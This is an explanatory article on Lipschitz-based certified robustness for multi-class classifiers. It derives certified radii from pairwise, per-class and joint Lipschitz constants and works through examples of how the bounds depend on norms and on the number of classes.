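# Lipschitz constants of multi-class classifiers and certified robustness

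## From a score margin to a guaranteed radius

A classifier assigns an input to one of K classes. In most work on this topic, the input is an image, stored as a list of d pixel values, so it is a point x in d-dimensional space. A neural network classifier computes K scores (or logits) f_1(x), …, f_K(x) from that point and predicts the class with the highest score, an operation called argmax.

A small change to the input can alter which score is highest. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a deep image classifier's correct prediction wrong. A change δ that replaces the input x with x + δ is called a perturbation, and it is adversarial if someone chose it to alter the prediction. Testing a classifier against known attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand untried ones. A Lipschitz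 certificate uses an inequality instead of searching for attacks. If we know a limit on how fast the scores can change and how far the top score leads, we can calculate a minimum distance the input must move before another score can catch up.

### Distances, rates and margins

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓp norm of δ is (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p) for a finite p of at least 1, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest |δ_i|. Setting p = 2 gives Euclidean distance. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes the smallest successful perturbations as changing every pixel slightly under ℓ∞, changing a few pixels or even one under ℓ1, and being spread out but still localized under ℓ2. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing each of the 784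 values in a 28 × 28 grey-scale image by 0.036 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.036 but a Euclidean size of 0.036 × √784, or about 1.0. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

The rate of change is the Lipschitz constant. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

and L is the smallest number for which this holds. Both norms need stating, since the same function has different constants under different norms. For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, L equals the largest norm that the gradient reaches anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out. The function 3x has L = 3. The function x² on the whole real line has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without limit. Any number above L also satisfies the inequality, which matters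 a great deal in practice: nobody needs the exact constant of a network, only an upper bound on it. An underestimate, on the other hand, inflates the radius and voids the guarantee.

"Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz. The predicted label itself cannot be Lipschitz unless it is constant, because it jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

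The margin at x is the top score minus the highest score of any other class. A certified radius r at x comes with a proof that the prediction stays the same within distance r of x. The largest radius that could be certified is the distance from x to the decision boundary, so every certified radius is a lower bound on that distance.

### The two-class case

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, f = f_1 − f_2. The classifier predicts class 1 where f(x) is positive and class 2 where it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f is zero.

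Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and f(x) > 0. Take any point x′ at which the prediction is no longer class 1, so that f(x′) ≤ 0. Then

f(x) ≤ f(x) − f(x′) ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The left-hand inequality holds because f(x′) is not positive, and the right-hand one is the Lipschitz condition. Dividing by L shows that x′ lies at least f(x)/L away from x. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative f(x), so the certified radius is

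r = |f(x)| / L.

If f(x) = 0.6 and L = 2, the guaranteed radius is r = f(x)/L = 0.3. A perturbation of size 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.2, leaving at least 0.4, and the score cannot reach zero until the perturbation reaches size 0.3. The guarantee holds whether the perturbation comes from a deliberate attack or a faulty sensor. The bound on L depends only on the network, so it needs to be computed only once, and each new input then requires only one evaluation of f.

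The bound is exact for a linear score. Take f(x) = 1.2·x_1 + 1.6·x_2, whose gradient is (1.2, 1.6) everywhere and has length 2, and let x = (0.5, 0). The score is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3. The nearest point on the line f = 0 is (0.32, −0.24), which is exactly 0.3 from x. Hein and Andriushchenko prove the corresponding statement for linear classifiers with any number of classes. With more than two classes, the margin replaces |f(x)|, and the denominator can gain a factor of √2 or 2, depending on which Lipschitz constant one knows.

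### Why a large margin alone proves nothing

Multiplying every score of a classifier by 10 doesn't change the order of the scores, so the predictions and the decision boundary stay the same. The margin grows tenfold, but so does L, because the scores change ten times as fast. In the example, f(x) becomes 6, L becomes 20, and r is still 0.3.

Rescaling the scores does change the classifier's apparent confidence. Softmax, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, turns a lead of 0.6 between two classes into a probability of about 65% for the winner, and a lead of 6 into 99.8%. A user who looked only at the probability would think the rescaled classifier was safer, even though both classifiers make the same decision at every point. Ordinary training makes this mistake more likely because the standard cross-entropy loss rewards large differences between the scores and does not penalize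 steepness.

Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard 56-layer network (ResNet-56) classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 units per unit of distance. They compare it with a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34 after including the factor √2 for several classes. The 1-Lipschitz network therefore has about a thirtieth of the margin but keeps the same prediction over more than three times the distance. This is only one image, but the comparison if anything understates the difference, because 0.24 is a proved minimum, while 0.07 is the distance to a boundary point that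 they found, and a nearer one may exist.

A limit on L rules out no decision rule that a Lipschitz classifier can implement. A classifier only needs the order of its scores, and dividing all of them by L gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same decisions. The limit does reduce the margin, which may end up too small for a useful radius. It also restricts how well a network can fit a function when the values themselves matter. Liang and Huang raise this objection to small global constants in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, with the example of 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches 4, so no 1-Lipschitz function can fit it well.

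### When the certificate falls short of the true distance

The radius |f(x)|/L equals the distance to the boundary only if the score falls at rate L along the entire shortest path to it. Otherwise the radius is smaller than this distance, sometimes by a lot, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from x.

One remedy is to bound the slope only near x. The two-class form of Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem guarantees a radius equal to the smaller of |f(x)|/L_R and R, where L_R is the largest gradient norm within distance R of x. The cap at R is necessary because L_R bounds the slope only inside that ball. R is then chosen to make the guaranteed radius as large as possible. If the slope in the running example never exceeds 1 within 0.6 of x, the radius doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, even though L is still 2. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the local and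 global versions on networks with one hidden layer, using CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set. The global guarantee averaged between 13% and 69% of the local one, depending on the data set and the regularization, so the local guarantee was up to about eight times as large. The local version also takes more computation, since the slope bound has to be recomputed around every input.

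Liang and Huang assume that points of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, and prove that some neural network then classifies every point within ε of the data correctly even though its global Lipschitz constant is arbitrarily large. The steep parts can lie between the classes, where there are no data. A small certificate, or none at all, is therefore not evidence that a model is fragile. They also conclude that forcing the layers of a network to have small norms may be neither necessary nor effective for robustness. The theorem supports "not necessary", but it does not rule out using a small constant to prove robustness in a certificate.

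In the two-class case, there is in principle a score function that gives an exact certificate. Let F(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This F is 1-Lipschitz, makes the same decisions as the original classifier, and certifies the exact distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to approximate F, called signed distance classifiers. The looseness therefore comes from the score function that training produces rather than from the inequality.

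Two other families of methods certify predictions without requiring the network to have a small Lipschitz constant. Exact verification encodes the network and the allowed perturbations as constraints for a solver, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and yields a radius that holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

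### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable near a given input. If a network misclassifies an image of a cat as a dog with a certified radius of 0.5, it also classifies every image within 0.5 of that one as a dog. The calculation of r does not use the true label, so it works for unlabeled images, but the radius does not show whether the prediction is correct. In the extreme case, a classifier that predicts the same class for every input has an infinite certified radius everywhere, but is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

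Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Suppose a model classifies four of five test images correctly, with certified radii of 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and misclassifies the fifth, with a radius of 0.7. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, but its certified robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is 40%, because only the images with radii 0.4 and 0.9 count. The fifth image has a large enough radius but is misclassified. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy on the test set, because some correctly classified images may be stable to ε even though their certified radius is smaller. Attacks give an upper bound, because each successful attack rules out an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is stable.

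### Where the method comes from

Bounding a network's sensitivity layer by layer dates back to the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplying the layer bounds gives a bound for the whole network, which grows quickly with depth. Even if all eight layers had the lowest value, 2.75, the product would exceed 3,000. They noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples within some distance, but large bounds do not prove that such examples exist.

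Hein and Andriushchenko turned this into the first formal guarantee for a given input in 2017. Because a global constant already gave a much weaker guarantee with one hidden layer, they expected it to be too loose to be useful on deep networks. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama nevertheless used global bounds on deep networks in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). On a small test network with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as large. They estimated that a factor of 40 came from the layer-by-layer bound alone, which overstated the true global constant.

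They then trained the same network with the bound inside the loss, so that an example counted as well classified only if its margin was large relative to L. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, larger than the perturbation the attack had needed against the ordinary network, and the median gap between the certificate and the attack shrank to a factor of 1.72. Global constants that were too coarse for ordinarily trained networks became adequate when training kept them small. The gain was far smaller on a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers. The method certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images at 96.4% accuracy, and a modified version that raised the median above 0.08 lowered accuracy to 86%.

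## Joint, per-class and pairwise Lipschitz constants

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference f_1 − f_2, and dividing that difference by its Lipschitz constant gives the certified radius. With K classes, if the classifier predicts y at x, the gap f_y(x) − f_j(x) is positive for each of the K − 1 other classes j, and the prediction can change only if at least one gap falls to zero. A certificate therefore requires a bound on how fast each gap can shrink. This bound can come from the Lipschitz constant of the gap itself, the constants of its two scores, or the constant of the whole score vector. The three bounds give different radii for the same classifier and input.

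### Only the differences matter

Adding the same function of x to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predictions and the true distance from each input to the decision boundary also stay the same. But if every score has a slope of about 1 and we add 100·x_1 to each, every score then changes by about 100 units for each unit of movement along x_1. Anyone who looked at the scores one at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier had become about a hundred times as sensitive.

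Constants of score differences are immune to this problem, because the common term cancels.

### The pairwise certificate

The pairwise constant L_yj is the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_y − f_j. For any perturbation δ,

f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x) − f_j(x) − L_yj ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the gap divided by L_yj, so class j cannot catch up within that distance. This is the two-class argument applied to y and j alone. The prediction survives if no rival catches up, so the certified radius is the smallest of the K − 1 distances:

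r = min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_yj.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari et al., 2023) derives the certificate in this form and uses it to train networks. As in the two-class case, replacing L_yj with an upper bound keeps the guarantee valid but can make r smaller. The guarantee covers only perturbations strictly shorter than r, because at a distance of exactly r two scores may tie, and the prediction then depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

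The class that sets the minimum need not be the runner-up. A class ranked third or tenth has a larger gap to the top score, but it can still set the minimum if the difference between the two scores has a large enough Lipschitz constant.

A simpler version uses one constant for all rivals. The margin is the smallest of the gaps, and the minimum of several functions is no steeper than the steepest of them. Suppose every gap has a Lipschitz constant of at most M, and let k be the rival with the smallest gap at x′. Then the margin at x is at most the gap to k at x, which exceeds the margin at x′ by at most M‖x − x′‖. Swapping x and x′ gives the other direction. So the margin divided by the largest L_yj is also a certified radius. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) defines its certificate as the margin divided by the margin's own Lipschitz constant.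 Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, uses the largest pairwise constant of a linear final layer to decide when a classifier should abstain. The simpler radius can be smaller than the one from pairwise constants, because it divides the smallest gap by the largest constant even when the two belong to different rivals.

### Bounding a gap through its two scores

K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ten classes already have 45 pairwise constants. There are only ten per-class constants, one for each score. The triangle inequality turns them into a bound on every pair:

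|(f_i − f_j)(x) − (f_i − f_j)(x′)| ≤ |f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| + |f_j(x) − f_j(x′)| ≤ (L_i + L_j) ‖x − x′‖.

Hence L_ij ≤ L_i + L_j. Putting the sum in place of L_yj gives the per-class certificate:

r = min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / (L_y + L_j).

If every score has the same constant c, this becomes the margin divided by 2c. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the same change to the input lowers the top score and raises the rival score, both at the maximum rate c.

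For differentiable scores, the gradients determine when that worst case arises. The squared length of ∇f_i − ∇f_j equals ‖∇f_i‖² + ‖∇f_j‖² minus twice the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the length of their difference is the sum of their lengths, and the per-class bound is tight. If they have length 1 and are at right angles, the difference has length √2 rather than 2. If they are identical, the difference is zero, so the scores rise and fall together and the gap between them stays constant. Hein and Andriushchenko state the gradient form of the inequality and add that small pairwise constants do not imply small per-class ones. The classifier with 100·x_1 added to every score is an example.

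### Bounding a gap through the whole score vector

The joint constant L belongs to the vector f = (f_1, …, f_K), with Euclidean length on both the input and the scores. It is often the easiest to obtain, because it is a single number for the whole network. Let v = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the change in the scores, so that ‖v‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The gap between classes i and j changes by v_i − v_j. Write e_i for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then v_i − v_j is the inner product of e_i − e_j with v. The vector e_i − e_j has one entry equal to 1 and one equal to −1, so its length is √(1² + 1²) = √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, which gives

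|v_i − v_j| ≤ √2 ‖v‖ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖.

So L_ij ≤ √2 L for every pair. Because the bound is the same for all rivals, the one with the smallest gap always sets the radius, and the joint certificate needs only the margin:

r = margin / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this form in 2018, but used a pairwise version to compute the radii in their experiments. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) obtains the same factor by multiplying the network's matrix of derivatives by e_y − e_j.

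The factor is √2 rather than 2 because the joint constant L bounds the Euclidean norm of the change in all the scores together. If a perturbation δ lowers the top score by a and raises the rival score by b, then a² + b² cannot exceed (L‖δ‖)². The gap shrinks by a + b, which is at most √2 L‖δ‖, reached when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2. Per-class constants bound each score separately, so if both constants equal L, a and b may both reach L‖δ‖ and the factor is 2.

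These two factors are easy to confuse. Consider two classes with scores x and −x on the real line. Each score has constant 1. The pair (x, −x) has joint constant √(1² + 1²) = √2, and the difference 2x has constant 2, which is √2 times the joint constant. Luo and colleagues justify the bound √2 L with the rule for stacking functions, under which the squares of the constants add. That rule bounds the constant of the stacked pair, not of the difference, and applying it to the difference here would give √2, which is too small. Their formula is correct because its L is the joint constant. Replacing L with a per-class constant could overstate the radius by a factor of √2 and invalidate the guarantee.

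### Which certificate is largest

The two inequalities combine into

L_ij ≤ min(√2 L, L_i + L_j).

A smaller denominator gives a larger radius, so the pairwise certificate is at least as large as both of the others.

Neither the joint nor the per-class certificate always gives the larger radius. For the classifier f(x) = x, whose scores are the input coordinates, the joint constant and every per-class constant are 1, so the joint radius is margin/√2 and the per-class radius is only margin/2. This is the largest advantage the joint certificate can have. The absolute value of one entry of a vector is at most the vector's norm, so L_i ≤ L and L_i + L_j ≤ 2L, and the per-class radius is therefore at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the joint radius.

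The joint certificate can also be smaller than the per-class certificate by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a third class has a score with a very large Lipschitz constant but also trails by a very large gap. The per-class certificate divides that gap by the large constant, so the third class may not reduce the certificate at all. The joint certificate divides the smallest gap, which belongs to another rival, by a constant at least as large as the third class's.

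The comparison also depends on how L was obtained. The stacking rule combines the per-class constants into a joint constant, √(L_1² + … + L_K²). A joint radius computed from this constant never exceeds the per-class radius, because (L_i + L_j)² ≤ 2(L_i² + L_j²) and the other classes only add to the sum under the root. The constant also tends to grow with the number of classes. This limit on the radius does not apply when the joint constant is computed directly from the network's layers, and that constant may well be smaller.

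All of this assumes exact constants, but in practice only upper bounds are available. A crude bound on L_ij can exceed √2 L, and the pairwise radius is then smaller than the one computed from √2 L. Every available bound is valid, however, and the method can differ between rivals. One can therefore compute the radius for each rival from its smallest bound, then take the minimum of these radii.

### A three-class example

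Suppose a classifier gives an input the scores (3.0, 2.2, 1.0), so it predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.8. The per-class constants are (1, 1, 5), and the pairwise constants are L_12 = 1.2 and L_13 = 4.5. The stacking rule gives a joint constant of √(1 + 1 + 25) = √27, or about 5.20, and √2 times that is about 7.35.

| Constants used | Distance before class 2 can catch up | Distance before class 3 can catch up | Certified radius |
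|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.667 | 2.0 / 4.5 = 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Per-class | 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.400 | 2.0 / (1 + 5) = 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Largest pairwise constant for both rivals | 0.8 / 4.5 = 0.178 | 2.0 / 4.5 = 0.444 | 0.178 |
| Joint, assembled as √27 | 0.8 / 7.35 = 0.109 | 2.0 / 7.35 = 0.272 | 0.109 |

Class 3 determines both the pairwise and the per-class radius. Its score is two and a half times as far below the top score as the runner-up's is, but its gap to the top score can change almost four times as fast as the runner-up's gap. Checking only the runner-up would give a radius of 0.667 from the pairwise constants or 0.400 from the per-class ones, and each is larger than the radius those constants guarantee. The 0.400 radius is still safe, but we know this only from the pairwise constants, which certify 0.444.

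The joint radius is small mainly because it combines the runner-up's narrow gap with the steepness of class 3, rather than because the constant is assembled from the three scores. Even the exact joint constant is at least 5, the constant of the third score alone, so no joint certificate for this classifier could exceed 0.8/(√2 × 5), or about 0.113.

A linear classifier shows how far a certified radius can fall short of the true distance to the decision boundary. Let the three class scores be 3.0, 2.2 and 1.0 at x, with gradients (1, 0), (0.28, 0.96) and (2.875, 4.091). The per-class Lipschitz constants are the gradient lengths, 1, 1 and 5, and the pairwise constants between class 1 and the other two are 1.2 and 4.5. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee is exact for linear scores, so the true distance is the pairwise radius, 0.444. At the nearest boundary point, classes 1 and 3 tie at about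 3.19, while class 2, the runner-up at x, scores 2.64. The exact joint constant is about 5.12, which gives a radius of 0.110, about a quarter of the true distance.

Subtracting the same function from every score can improve the per-class radius. In this example, subtracting f_1 leaves all predictions unchanged and gives the scores 0, −0.8 and −2.0 at x, with per-class constants 0, 1.2 and 4.5. The per-class radius at x is then 2.0/(0 + 4.5) = 0.444, the same as the pairwise one. The per-class bound can still be loose at other inputs. Where the classifier predicts class 2, the per-class bound against class 3 is 1.2 + 4.5 = 5.7, while the pairwise constant L_23 is only about 4.07.

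### Other norms

The joint certificate has a version for every ℓp norm. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the score vector with the ℓp norm on both inputs and scores, then

r = 2^(1/p) · margin / (2L),

where r is now an ℓp distance. This gives margin/L for p = 1, margin/(√2 L) for p = 2 and margin/(2L) for p = ∞. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove it by working out the smallest change in the scores that could alter the prediction.

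Suppose the perturbation δ makes some rival j draw level with y or overtake it. Ignore all the other scores, which can only reduce the measured change. The top score and the rival start a gap g apart and must at least meet. The cheapest way for them to meet is halfway, with the top score falling by g/2 and the rival rising by g/2. (For p = 1 other splits cost the same, but none costs less.) The ℓp size of this change is

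((g/2)^p + (g/2)^p)^(1/p) = 2^(1/p) · g/2.

The Lipschitz condition bounds the change in the scores by L‖δ‖, so L‖δ‖ is at least 2^(1/p) · g/2. Since g is at least the margin, dividing by L gives the formula.

Papers write this result in different ways. Brau and colleagues write the radius as margin/(2^(1/q) L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, write it as 2^((1−p)/p) · margin/L and set the radius to zero for misclassified inputs. The two formulas are equal because (1−p)/p = 1/p − 1 = −1/q.

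The factor comes entirely from the norm on the scores. Under the ℓ1 norm, the movements of the two scores add up to at most L‖δ‖, so the gap between them shrinks by at most that much. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each score may move by the full L‖δ‖, as with per-class constants. The joint constant is then the largest per-class constant, and the joint certificate is the per-class certificate with that constant used for every class.

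The constant L also depends on the norms, and each radius measures a different kind of distance, so the better factor at p = 1 does not make the ℓ1 certificate stronger. Using a Euclidean constant in the ℓ1 formula would not give a valid certificate.

### No better radius follows from L alone

Zhang and colleagues also show that their bound is tight when only the Lipschitz property is known. They describe a function with the same L and the same scores at x for which some perturbation of exactly the certified size moves the top score and one rival to their midpoint and leaves the other scores unchanged. Since the classifier could be this function, L and the scores at x are not enough to certify a larger radius.

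For example, the classifier f(x) = x preserves every distance, so L = 1 in every ℓp norm. At the input (0.9, 0.3) the margin is 0.6, and the nearest tie is at (0.6, 0.6). Its distance from the input is 0.6 in the ℓ1 norm, about 0.424 in the Euclidean norm and 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. These distances equal the radii that the formula gives.

Zhang and colleagues construct a more realistic classifier for which the factor 2 for ℓ∞ is also unavoidable. Their inputs are lists of zeros and ones, so any two different inputs are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The score of each class is minus the distance to the nearest training example of that class. These scores are 1-Lipschitz, and every training example has a margin of 1, so the certified radius is 1/2. No classifier could have a larger certified radius at both of two examples with different labels, because the balls around them would overlap and the points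 in the overlap would need both labels.

Per-class and pairwise certificates are also optimal given only the constants they use. If only L_y and L_j are known, the top score can fall at rate L_y while the rival score rises at rate L_j in the same direction, so that they meet at a distance of exactly (f_y − f_j)/(L_y + L_j). The pairwise certificate improves on this by accounting for how much the two scores change together.

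A bound that is tight in this sense is tight over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but it may be loose for a particular network. Massena and colleagues call such bounds pessimistic because they allow for every change in the scores of size up to L‖δ‖, even though there may be no perturbation δ that produces the harmful change in the actual network.

### Using slopes near the input

One way to exclude some of those impossible changes is to use only the slopes near x, as in the two-class form of Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem. The full theorem does this for every pair of classes. It applies to classifiers whose scores have continuous derivatives. Let L_yj(R) be the largest size of the gradient difference ∇f_y − ∇f_j at any point within distance R of x. If ℓp measures the distance, then ℓq measures the gradients, again with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The theorem certifies the radius

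r = max over R > 0 of min{ min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_yj(R), R }.

The proof follows the gap along the straight line from x to x + δ. The gap changes by the integral of the gradient difference multiplied by δ. By Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other norms, this change is at most ‖δ‖ times the average size of the gradient difference along the line. δ can produce a tie only if this product is at least the gap at x. If the whole line lies within distance R of x, the average is at most L_yj(R), so ‖δ‖ must be at least the gap divided by L_yj(R).

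If the line leaves the ball, the proof shows only that ‖δ‖ exceeds R. A successful perturbation must therefore be at least as long as the smaller of the two numbers, so the certified radius cannot exceed R.

A larger R raises the cap on the certified radius, but the ball may also take in steeper regions, which increases L_yj(R) and lowers the ratio. Take a nonlinear network with the scores and global constants of the three-class example, and suppose that within 0.7 of x the gradient differences never exceed 1.2 for class 2 and 2.5 for class 3. The ratios are then 0.8/1.2 = 0.667 and 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. With R = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5, the radius of the ball. With R = 0.7, it is 0.667, the ratio for the runner-up, class 2. If a ball of radius 0.9 contains a point where the difference for class 3 reaches its global maximum of 4.5, the certified radius for that ball drops to 0.444. Taking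 the maximum over R selects a ball that avoids the steep region.

Hein and Andriushchenko expect local constants to be small well inside a class, because an ideal robust classifier's scores are nearly constant there and change sharply only between classes. If the inputs are restricted, for example to pixel values between 0 and 1, the maximum needs to cover only the part of the ball that satisfies the restriction.

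The difficulty is computing L_yj(R), which again requires a guaranteed upper bound. For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko bound the input to each hidden unit across the ball. If the unit's weight vector is u, its input can change by at most R‖u‖ in the Euclidean case. This limits how steep the unit's activation function can be anywhere in the ball. A unit that stays off throughout the ball contributes almost nothing to the bound, whereas a global bound has to treat it as fully active. They used a smooth approximation of ReLU, max(0, x), because ReLU has a kink at zero and so does not meet the theorem's condition. The same technique works in principle for deeper networks, but they note that the amount of computation grows quickly, because almost every path through the network must be treated separately.

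Even with exact local constants, a certificate does not always recover the true distance to the decision boundary. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity* proves that local certificates share this basic limitation with global ones. Its proof constructs a point exactly ε from the decision boundary where dividing the margin by the local constant fails to certify a radius of ε.

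## How the bound depends on the number of classes

None of the formulas for the certified radius contains the number of classes, K, so K matters only through its effect on their inputs. More classes can raise the Lipschitz constant L and reduce the gaps between scores that a classifier can reach. The increase in L often comes from the method used to compute it, and a different method removes it. The reduction in score gaps is a real geometric effect, but it is small if the network has enough features.

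### The factor √K

Suppose all we know about a classifier is that each of its K scores has Lipschitz constant 1. The stacking rule then gives a joint constant of √(1² + … + 1²) = √K, and the joint certificate is

r = margin / (√2 · √K) = margin / √(2K).

The per-class certificate for the same scores is margin/(1 + 1), or half the margin, for any K. The table compares the two certificates for a margin of 1. Its figures follow from the stacking rule and the certificate formulas, not from a published paper.

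| K | Joint constant from stacking | Joint certificate divides by | Joint radius | Per-class radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.5 | 0.224 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.1 | 0.071 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 44.7 | 0.022 | 0.500 |

The per-class and joint certificates give the same radius for two classes, but for 1,000 classes the per-class radius is about 22 times as large. The difference comes from the norm used to measure v, the change in the scores under a perturbation δ. The per-class constants guarantee that |v_i| ≤ ‖δ‖ for every i, which bounds the ℓ∞ norm of v. The joint certificate uses the Euclidean norm, and a vector with K entries of size ‖δ‖ has Euclidean length √K ‖δ‖, so the constant rises to √K. The joint certificate then covers a worst case in which only the top score and one rival change, each by √(K/2) ‖δ‖, or about 22‖δ‖ for 1,000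 classes, although neither can change by more than ‖δ‖.

Other norms on the scores avoid this loss. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) defines the Lipschitz condition one score at a time, which amounts to using the ℓ∞ norm. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) builds an output norm for multi-class problems from the differences e_i − e_j, which directly measures changes in the gaps between scores.

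Even in the Euclidean norm, the joint Lipschitz constant grows to √K only in the worst case. For differentiable scores, it is the largest spectral norm, over all inputs, of the matrix whose K rows are the gradients of the scores. When the gradients all have length 1, the spectral norm is √K if they lie along one line and 1 if they are orthogonal. A network whose whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz by construction has a certified radius of margin/√2 for any number of classes.

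However, K perpendicular gradients need at least K dimensions. Suppose the K gradients at some input have length 1 but span only m dimensions. The squares of the singular values add up to K, and at most m of them are nonzero, so the largest singular value is at least √(K/m). With 1,000 classes and 100 dimensions, the joint constant is at least √10, or about 3.2. This lower bound is also a direct calculation rather than a published result.

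### Scores that move together

The joint certificate can shrink with K even when no perturbation can change the prediction. Let class i have the score f_i(x) = u·x + b_i, where u is a unit vector shared by all classes and b_i is an offset specific to class i. All K scores have gradient u, so the joint constant is √K and each per-class constant is 1. The differences between scores are b_i − b_j everywhere, so every pairwise constant is 0. The class with the largest b_i has the highest score at every input, so the true distance to the decision boundary is infinite.

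For a margin of 1 and K = 1,000, the joint certificate gives this classifier a radius of 0.022 and the per-class certificate gives 0.5. The true radius is unbounded, but only the pairwise constants show this. The per-class radius does not depend on K here, but it is still far too small.

Subtracting the average of the K scores from each score would fix the joint certificate in this example, because the centred scores are constant. Centring leaves every gap unchanged, and it never increases the joint constant because it is an orthogonal projection of the score vector. But it does not always remove the factor √K. Suppose K is even, and half the scores have gradient u while the other half have gradient −u. The average gradient is zero, so centring changes no slope, and the joint constant is still √K. If the top score and the runner-up are in opposite halves, the gap between them closes at a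 rate of at most 2, and the true distance is half the margin. The per-class certificate equals this distance, while the joint certificate is too small by a factor of √(K/2). Both examples are illustrative and not taken from a paper.

### The room for K classes in feature space

Adding a class without changing the existing scores can only lower a certified radius or leave it unchanged, because the predicted class must also keep a higher score than the new class. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) derives a stability bound for linear classifiers that depends on the distances between the classes' weight vectors, and connects it with the observation that classifiers with many classes are easier to fool than two-class ones. How much the number of classes K affects the bound therefore depends on how far apart K weight vectors can be.

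Suppose a network computes m features h(x) and then the scores f_i(x) = w_i·h(x), where h is 1-Lipschitz with values in the unit ball and every class direction w_i has length 1. The pairwise constant of classes i and j is then at most ‖w_i − w_j‖. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses this constant in its certificate.

Suppose the network maps an input of class y exactly to h(x) = w_y. Its gap to class j is 1 − w_y·w_j. Because both vectors have length 1, ‖w_y − w_j‖² = 2(1 − w_y·w_j), so the gap is half the squared distance between the two directions. Dividing by ‖w_y − w_j‖ gives

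radius against class j = ‖w_y − w_j‖ / 2.

The radius that all classes can share is therefore half the smallest distance between any two class directions. To maximize it, we have to place K points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible.

Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames*, give a short proof of the best possible distance. The squared length of the sum of the K vectors cannot be negative. It equals K plus the inner products of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so the largest of these inner products is at least −1/(K − 1). The smallest squared distance is then at most 2 + 2/(K − 1) = 2K/(K − 1), and half the distance gives

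r = √(K / (2(K − 1))).

Only a regular simplex, in which all K points are equally far apart, reaches this value. Examples are two opposite points, an equilateral triangle and a regular tetrahedron. The radius is 1 for two classes, 0.866 for three and 0.745 for ten, and it tends to 1/√2, or about 0.707, as K grows. Going from two classes to any larger number therefore reduces the radius by at most about 29%, and going from ten to 1,000 reduces it by only about 5%.

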